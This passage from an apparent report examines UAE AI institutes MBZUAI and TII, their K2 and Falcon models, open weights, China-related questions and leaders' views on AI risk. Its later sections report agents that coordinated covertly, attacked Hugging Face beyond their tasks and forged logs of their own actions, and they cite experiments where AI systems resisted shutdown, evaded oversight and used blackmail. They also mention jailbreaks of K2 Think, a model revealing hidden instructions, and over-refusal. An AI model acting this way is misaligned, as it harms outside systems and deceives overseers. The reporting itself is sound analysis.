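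MBZUAI described all this as "IFM-curated data", which is accurate if "curated" means that IFM chose the data. The UAE can keep running and changing V2 whatever Alibaba or OpenAI does next, which is a real gain over the first version. But IFM still depended on foreign models to build V2, and the chip partner, Cerebras, is American.

The download page for V2, IFM's *K2 Think V2*, also requires users to agree not to use the model for illegal or harmful activities, a restriction like the one in TII's newer Falcon licences.

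### K2 Horizon

IFM released its latest models, the six in the K2 Horizon family, on 3 September 2026. The smallest has 0.9 billion parameters and is meant for phones and other small devices. The largest has 375 billion and uses about 23 billion of them for each token. Xing told Reuters that the aim was to set a reference point for "what a truly open model release can look like", according to The Express Tribune's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026). He also wanted to show policymakers and regulators that "openness and competitive performance are not mutually exclusive."

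The release was less open on its first day than he suggested. Cornelißen checked the files on 4 September and confirmed that all six models carried the Apache 2.0 licence. But the links to the training data led to pages the public could not open. The largest model's own page, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, said that the data, training code and intermediate checkpoints "will be released". Cornelißen considered this a premature announcement rather than fraud, and advised anyone who needed the full materials to wait.

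IFM has since delivered most of them. Its November technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), links to 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, the logs of 58 training runs and 17 collections of code. The main gap is the data from the later stages of training, which teach the model to reason and carry out tasks. IFM published the programs that generate this data rather than the full data. Others can produce something similar, but probably not an exact copy, because language models usually give different answers each time. The ETH researchers' check would therefore be harder to repeat on those stages.

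Test results support Xing's claim about performance fairly well. In *MBZUAI's K2 Horizon 375B Leaps 30 Points* (2026), the financial news site 24/7 Wall St. reported that Artificial Analysis gave the largest model 47 points on its general index, 30 more than the model's predecessor. In IFM's own tests, the model ranked first or second among five recent open-weight models on most coding and agent tasks but was clearly weak in expert-level science.

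| Model | Date | Parameters | Outside base model | What the developers published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amber, CrystalCoder | December 2023 | 6.7 billion each | None | Weights, data, code, checkpoints and training records |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | None | Weights, data, code, 140 checkpoints and training records |
| K2 Think | September 2025 | 32 billion | Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | Weights, code and IFM's own training data, but not Qwen's |
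| K2-V2 | December 2025 | 70 billion | None | Weights, data and training history |
| K2 Think V2 | January 2026 | 70 billion | None (uses K2-V2) | Weights, code and the data added to K2-V2 |
| K2 Horizon | September 2026 | 0.9 to 375 billion | None | Weights at launch; by November also checkpoints, logs, code and the data from the main stage of training |

### The questions about China

In MBZUAI's *Q&A with Eric Xing* (September 2024), Xing answered questions about the university's links to China and his own. MBZUAI did not name the people who raised these concerns or cite any report by them, so it is hard to judge how strong their case was. Xing's answers give some idea of the evidence. He mentioned affiliations and joint appearances with people of Chinese background, "as cited in research papers or advisory capacities", and answered questions about the trustees' outside ties, the university's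 chips and an award he received in 2017.

Xing said that since becoming president he had not dealt with China's government or its state-owned companies over the university's policies, partners or sponsors. He said his faculty's contacts with Chinese colleagues were normal among leading academics and did not imply foreign influence. He warned that suspicion could unfairly target people for their ethnicity or national origin. That warning is fair, and joint papers and shared conferences are weak evidence of state influence. But outsiders have only his word that there was no such official contact, because no public document could confirm it, though a signed agreement could disprove it.

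He also said that the university had bought its chips legally and in full compliance with US export controls. The sellers and the American officials who license such exports could check this, but the public can't see the purchase records. A lawful purchase also wouldn't show who uses the chips afterwards. Xing said that MBZUAI controlled access to its facilities, and that its researchers and students had similar access to that of international students at American universities.

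Xing said that he received US government funding only for work in the US as a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and that he had disclosed both jobs to the institutions and funding agencies. His answer about funding is the easiest to check, because American science agencies publish many of their grants with the names of the researcher and the institution. The disclosures are not generally public.

The award was called "Zhongguancun Overseas Strategic Scientist", after Beijing's technology district. Xing described it as a printed card he received at a Silicon Valley event, with no payment or commitments. He said that a California city government had co-sponsored the event and that scholars at Stanford, Berkeley and MIT had received the same award. The other recipients and the city could confirm much of this.

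Xing cited openness as part of his defence, noting that the university's projects were open-source. This reduces the concern about models being smuggled out, since anyone can download them for free. It increases the concern that China might benefit from the research at all, because Chinese laboratories can use the K2 models like everyone else. In the clearest technical link so far, the technology came from China, when IFM built K2 Think on Alibaba's Qwen. Qwen's weights are publicly available, so using them required no dealings with the Chinese government.

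## What have these leaders said and done about AI safety?

Eric Xing thinks fears that AI will wipe out humanity are exaggerated, and he has argued the point in public far more fully than anyone at ATRC or TII. Al Bannai, Aaraj and Hacid have talked mostly about data security and national control instead. MBZUAI's model builders test K2 for harmful behaviour and publish the failures, while TII has left much of that testing to Falcon's users. Neither institution appears to have said how dangerous a model would have to be for it to keep the weights private.

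### Xing's 2023 essay

Xing set out his position in November 2023, days after the British government hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He had already opposed that year's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. His target in *The RenAIssance* (2023) was existential risk from AI, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The argument runs roughly like this:

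- Nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change have done visible harm, while the threat from AI still belongs to science fiction.
- Predictions of superhuman AI extend a few years of fast growth into the future, but physical laws, energy and the limits of a given method eventually stop any such growth.
- A chatbot would have to become generally intelligent, then superintelligent, then hostile. Each jump needs breakthroughs that are "likely impossible".
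- AI is mostly digital, so people have many chances to stop it before it affects the physical world.
- The regulation that governments were discussing would help large technology companies and hurt start-ups and open-source developers.

He concluded that people who warn of extinction had ignored "the obligation of scientific proof" and were panicking governments into bad rules.

The point about cost is reasonable, because a big company can spread its spending on lawyers and audits over many more customers. But Xing also wrote that the regulation was "designed to undermine the open-source AI community", and he gave no evidence for that motive, although he demanded evidence from others in the same essay. A rule can also favour large companies and still address a real danger. Xing had an interest in the outcome, as his LLM360 project released its first open models a month later. The version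 in The National, *Ignore the doomerists* (2023), says over-regulation benefits only "a small number of rich parties".

In Xing's main analogy, someone pedals a bicycle faster and faster, then adds a motor and lighter materials, but nobody should conclude that the bicycle will eventually fly. A cyclist did pedal an aircraft across the English Channel in 1979, but that took a new design rather than a faster bicycle. This is close to what Xing means when he writes that general intelligence would need "major paradigm disruptions". His analogy is a reason to doubt that today's methods are enough, but a much weaker reason to think nobody will find better ones, especially when so many laboratories, including his own, are looking.

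### The case for taking the risk seriously

Xing complained that the public was hearing from influencers and a few big names instead of "real researchers". Many of the people giving the warnings are researchers, although that doesn't make them right. One is Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Ex-Google DeepMind Researcher Adds to Warnings That AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’* (2026) reported two more in September, including Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic partly because colleagues believed AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

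Their best argument is that a capable enough AI system could resist control simply because control interferes with its goal, even if the system isn't conscious and doesn't hate anyone. Developers cannot write a goal directly into a language model. They train it on examples and scores, then check how it behaves, so it may learn a goal slightly different from the one they wanted. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more computing power and harder to reach after someone switches the system off.

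Bengio made a version of this case at Davos in January 2026, with Xing beside him, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Next Phase of Intelligence* (2026). He pointed to experiments in which AI systems tried to avoid shutdown, evaded oversight and were willing to use blackmail. He also compared AI to nuclear power, where society accepts only a tiny chance of an accident because the harm would be so severe. On this view, Xing sets the wrong standard by demanding proof that AI can cause extinction, because that proof might come too late to be useful and even a small probability would justify precautions.

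Xing has accepted part of this argument. In a later interview with Ian Krietzberg for the newsletter The Deep View, he said that a system told to work endlessly on a very hard objective might keep training itself and burn enough energy to cause an environmental disaster. He called that "a real risk" and said a person should always be able to turn such a system off. Bengio worries about much the same mechanism. They disagree about whether a system could ever become capable enough to stop people from turning it off, and Xing seems confident that it could not. In the worst case, he told Krietzberg, people could shut down their machines, go back to the caves and survive.

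### Has Xing changed his mind?

Two years before the essay, Xing sounded more worried about powerful models. In Wired Middle East's *The head of Abu Dhabi’s AI university* (2021), he warned that researchers were building "monster models" without understanding the smaller ones. He said physicists don't build an atomic bomb big enough to blow up the Earth, but in AI "we actually don't know what's going to happen in many cases, which is dangerous". He imagined a model at a power plant giving bad advice that nobody noticed until there was an industrial accident.

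Even in 2021, he thought an apocalypse like the one in *The Terminator* was technically impossible for at least a few hundred years. His 2021 interview and 2023 essay don't contradict each other on extinction, but he took very different positions in them on acting without understanding. In the interview, with Wired Middle East, he wanted developers to have a theory of what models learn before making them bigger. In the essay, he praised a shift away from "an insistence on understanding everything prior to acting". He also asked in 2021 whether anyone really needed a model with 100 billion parameters. The largest K2 Horizon model has 375 billion, although it uses only a fraction of them at a time.

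He gave more detail about his views on regulation in the interview with Krietzberg. He compared AI to medicine and genetic engineering, which also carry serious risks, and said governments should regulate products, distribution and users but leave science mostly alone. He blamed deepfakes on the people who make them, just as he would blame a shooting on the shooter and not the gun. He thought international agreement on AI was "absolutely achievable" but that it was too early in the technology's development for strict laws. He said that after the printing press was invented, Europe took about a century and went through terrible religious wars before it settled on common principles, and that regions that banned printing fell behind.

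The comparison with guns is odd support for his view, because many countries control who may own a gun as well as what people do with it. Governments can also control medicines and guns at the point of sale, but a developer who publishes weights for anyone to download has given up that point of control.

Xing's most recent substantial remarks on safety seem to be from Davos, where he was more sympathetic to Bengio's concerns than the essay would suggest. He criticised systems that complete all their training internally before anyone tests them against the real world, because people then have too few chances to spot danger. He admitted he didn't know exactly how to measure the risk and asked Bengio for his opinion. When Bengio called for both technical and societal guardrails, Xing replied "Absolutely". His tone has softened, but he still could not imagine current systems becoming superintelligent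 and coming after people.

Three months later he spoke to the Washington Post about world models, which simulate how an environment changes instead of predicting text. MBZUAI's account of the interview, *Beyond language* (2026), includes no remarks on safety.

Xing has repeatedly reassured people that current AI has no goals or agency and can't plan in the real world, but he is working on world models that would give AI more of these abilities. *For Eric Xing, Purpose Should Drive Intelligence* (Currin, 2025) reports that he told an audience at Columbia University that "our aim should be goal-oriented agents" that use simulation to plan. In the same talk, he joked that a cat was probably smarter than a language model. If his research succeeds, the limitations he finds reassuring will start to disappear. At Davos, he acknowledged that AI with its own curiosity would show signs of identity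 and agency, but said the field was "very far from there".

### What the Hugging Face attack showed

Some of these limitations disappeared sooner than Xing expected. At Davos, he said of language models, "Right now, we haven't seen two LMs collaborating yet," according to MBZUAI's *Eric Xing explores the 'next phase of intelligence' at Davos* (2026). He added that the models did not know their own limits and could not divide a job "into two or 100" parts.

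In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents did something very similar during a cybersecurity test in which OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry for the evaluation organisation METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, where TII and MBZUAI publish their models.

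The agents organised themselves well. One handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed parts of their work to other agents. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records investigators examined contained small, successful forgeries.

This is strong evidence against Xing's claim that models could not yet cooperate. It also weakens his argument that software must pass many human checkpoints before it does harm. That may be true of physical harm, but the agents attacked another company's computers without asking anyone, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

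Other parts of his case still hold. The agents seem to have been trying to find out how the test was scored, not to hurt people or take over anything. The incident can be explained without assuming that they were conscious or hostile. It doesn't show that AI can cause extinction, and it has no bearing on whether regulation favours large companies. It even partly supports Xing on transparency, because the models were closed and the investigators could study the agents' reasoning only because OpenAI gave them access.

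### What TII's leaders have said

Neither Al Bannai nor Aaraj appears to have taken a public position on existential risk, so it is unclear whether they share Xing's view. Their best-known remarks on related subjects are about who controls data and technology. Al Bannai's point that a company can run Falcon without sending its data to TII is about privacy. Aaraj's phrase "sovereign technologies" is about national independence, and her background is in cryptography, which protects systems from outsiders. Privacy, independence and security can be valuable, but they don't necessarily make a model less likely to help a criminal or disobey its user.

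Xing has also used "security" in this narrower sense. When he answered questions about China in 2024, he called for "robust safeguards against unauthorized technology transfer", according to MBZUAI. Those safeguards would keep American technology from reaching unauthorized countries, but they wouldn't prevent accidents where its use is allowed.

Hacid's remark that TII could change its terms or add controls bears more directly on AI safety. Such changes would work for future models but not for those already released. Falcon 40B's Apache 2.0 licence is irrevocable, so anyone who follows its terms may keep using the model. Even where a newer licence lets TII tighten the rules, it cannot monitor what people do with copies on their own computers.

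TII made a more formal promise in May 2024, when it became one of the 16 original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul. Signatories agreed to publish a framework stating which severe risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep the risks below that level. The deadline for the framework was the Paris summit in February 2025. G42, which also signed, published its framework that month, but TII does not appear to have published one. MBZUAI did not sign the commitments.

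TII also does military work, and Al Bannai chairs the defence group EDGE. Three defence AI start-ups that came out of TII were shown publicly in June 2026. The safety of an AI weapon depends on things that chatbot tests don't cover, such as who approves a strike and what happens when the system misidentifies a target.

### How the institutions test their models

TII has left much of the responsibility for Falcon's safety to users. It warned on Falcon 180B's information page that the model would carry the stereotypes and biases common online, and recommended guardrails before any production use. TII's paper on its RefinedWeb dataset reported a basic check for toxic language, which found about as much as in The Pile, an earlier public dataset. Both disclosures are useful, but neither is a test of how a finished model responds to requests for help with a crime.

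MBZUAI has published more on safety. Cheng and colleagues reported that K2 Think averaged 0.75 out of 1 in their safety tests and did poorly against indirect attacks. They thanked G42 for its expertise in "safety protocols" and said that putting the system online for everyone would help them learn how to "battle-test" it.

According to SecurityWeek, the security company Adversa soon got past K2 Think's safeguards by exploiting the transparency meant to make its reasoning easy to check. This complicates Xing's view that transparency is a source of safety, because a system can reveal enough about its defences to help attackers as well as auditors.

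*K2-V2* reports tests of the next model on 72 sets of prompts, usually with 200 prompts from each, and compares it with K2 Think on 58 of them. The new model was safer in every category. The paper also reports that it sometimes refused harmless requests, repeated stereotypes, revealed its hidden instructions and gave in to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards.

Its written reasoning also sometimes didn't match its final answer. That may be the most important of these failures, because people often read a model's reasoning to find out what it is trying to do, and reasoning that may not match the answer is a less reliable warning.

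These tests mainly measure what a model will say. They don't show whether it could give an expert real help with a biological weapon, or how it would behave as an agent with access to other computers. Agent behavior has become a more pressing concern since the Hugging Face attack, and K2 Horizon's developers have advertised its performance on agent tasks.

Some of MBZUAI's academics work on safety too. Timothy Baldwin co-wrote a 2024 survey of red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), which Cheng and colleagues cited in their report. In June 2026 the university publicised its researchers' technique for removing watermarks from AI-made images in seconds. The technique exposed a possible weakness in one method of identifying fakes. Both projects deal with misuse more than loss of control.

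### The problem of open weights

Xing argues for openness on the grounds that secrecy doesn't last and doesn't make people safer. He told Krietzberg that a driver can take a Mercedes to any repair shop because many people understand how it works, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how it trained GPT. He thinks that if more people can study a model, more of them can find its faults and learn to contain them. He admitted that a "bad player" might turn an open model into a malicious tool, but thought such people would find what they needed elsewhere if the model were closed.

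Bengio agrees with much of this. At Davos he said that the open models available then did more good than harm and helped safety research. But he objects to releasing later models openly. He said it would plainly be wrong for a biologist to publish the DNA sequence of a virus that could kill half the planet, and that a future AI might be able to produce such sequences on demand.

Xing answered that the idea behind the nuclear bomb is already public, but people can't build one without the materials and a laboratory. Bengio replied that humans, and eventually robots, could do the physical work for an AI. Xing said that humans face checkpoints too.

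His answer is good for nuclear weapons, because the materials are scarce and governments guard them closely. It is less convincing for biology, where the equipment has many ordinary uses. It hardly works for cyberattacks, because an attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

Mistakes are also harder to fix in open models because nobody can recall downloaded weights. OpenAI can change or switch off a flawed model for everyone, while IFM can do so only for the version of K2 Think on its website. Users with the weights can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests, so the safety scores for IFM's release of K2-V2 may not hold for versions that others make from it.

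The K2 team's defence was that better open models already existed. This doesn't settle the matter, because every developer just behind the leader can say the same, and a developer that takes the lead can't use that argument to decide what to do.

According to Digital Watch, Bengio would instead have a few powerful systems under shared control, with international treaties to stop any one company or government from dominating them. That would be very hard to negotiate, and Xing has good reason to worry about AI ending up in a few hands. He would rather have society adapt. At Davos he compared AI to a virus that people learn to live with. He said "There are some risks, some casualties", but the population grows stronger. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who was on the same panel, asked how people could make sure of a second chance if they bet wrongly.
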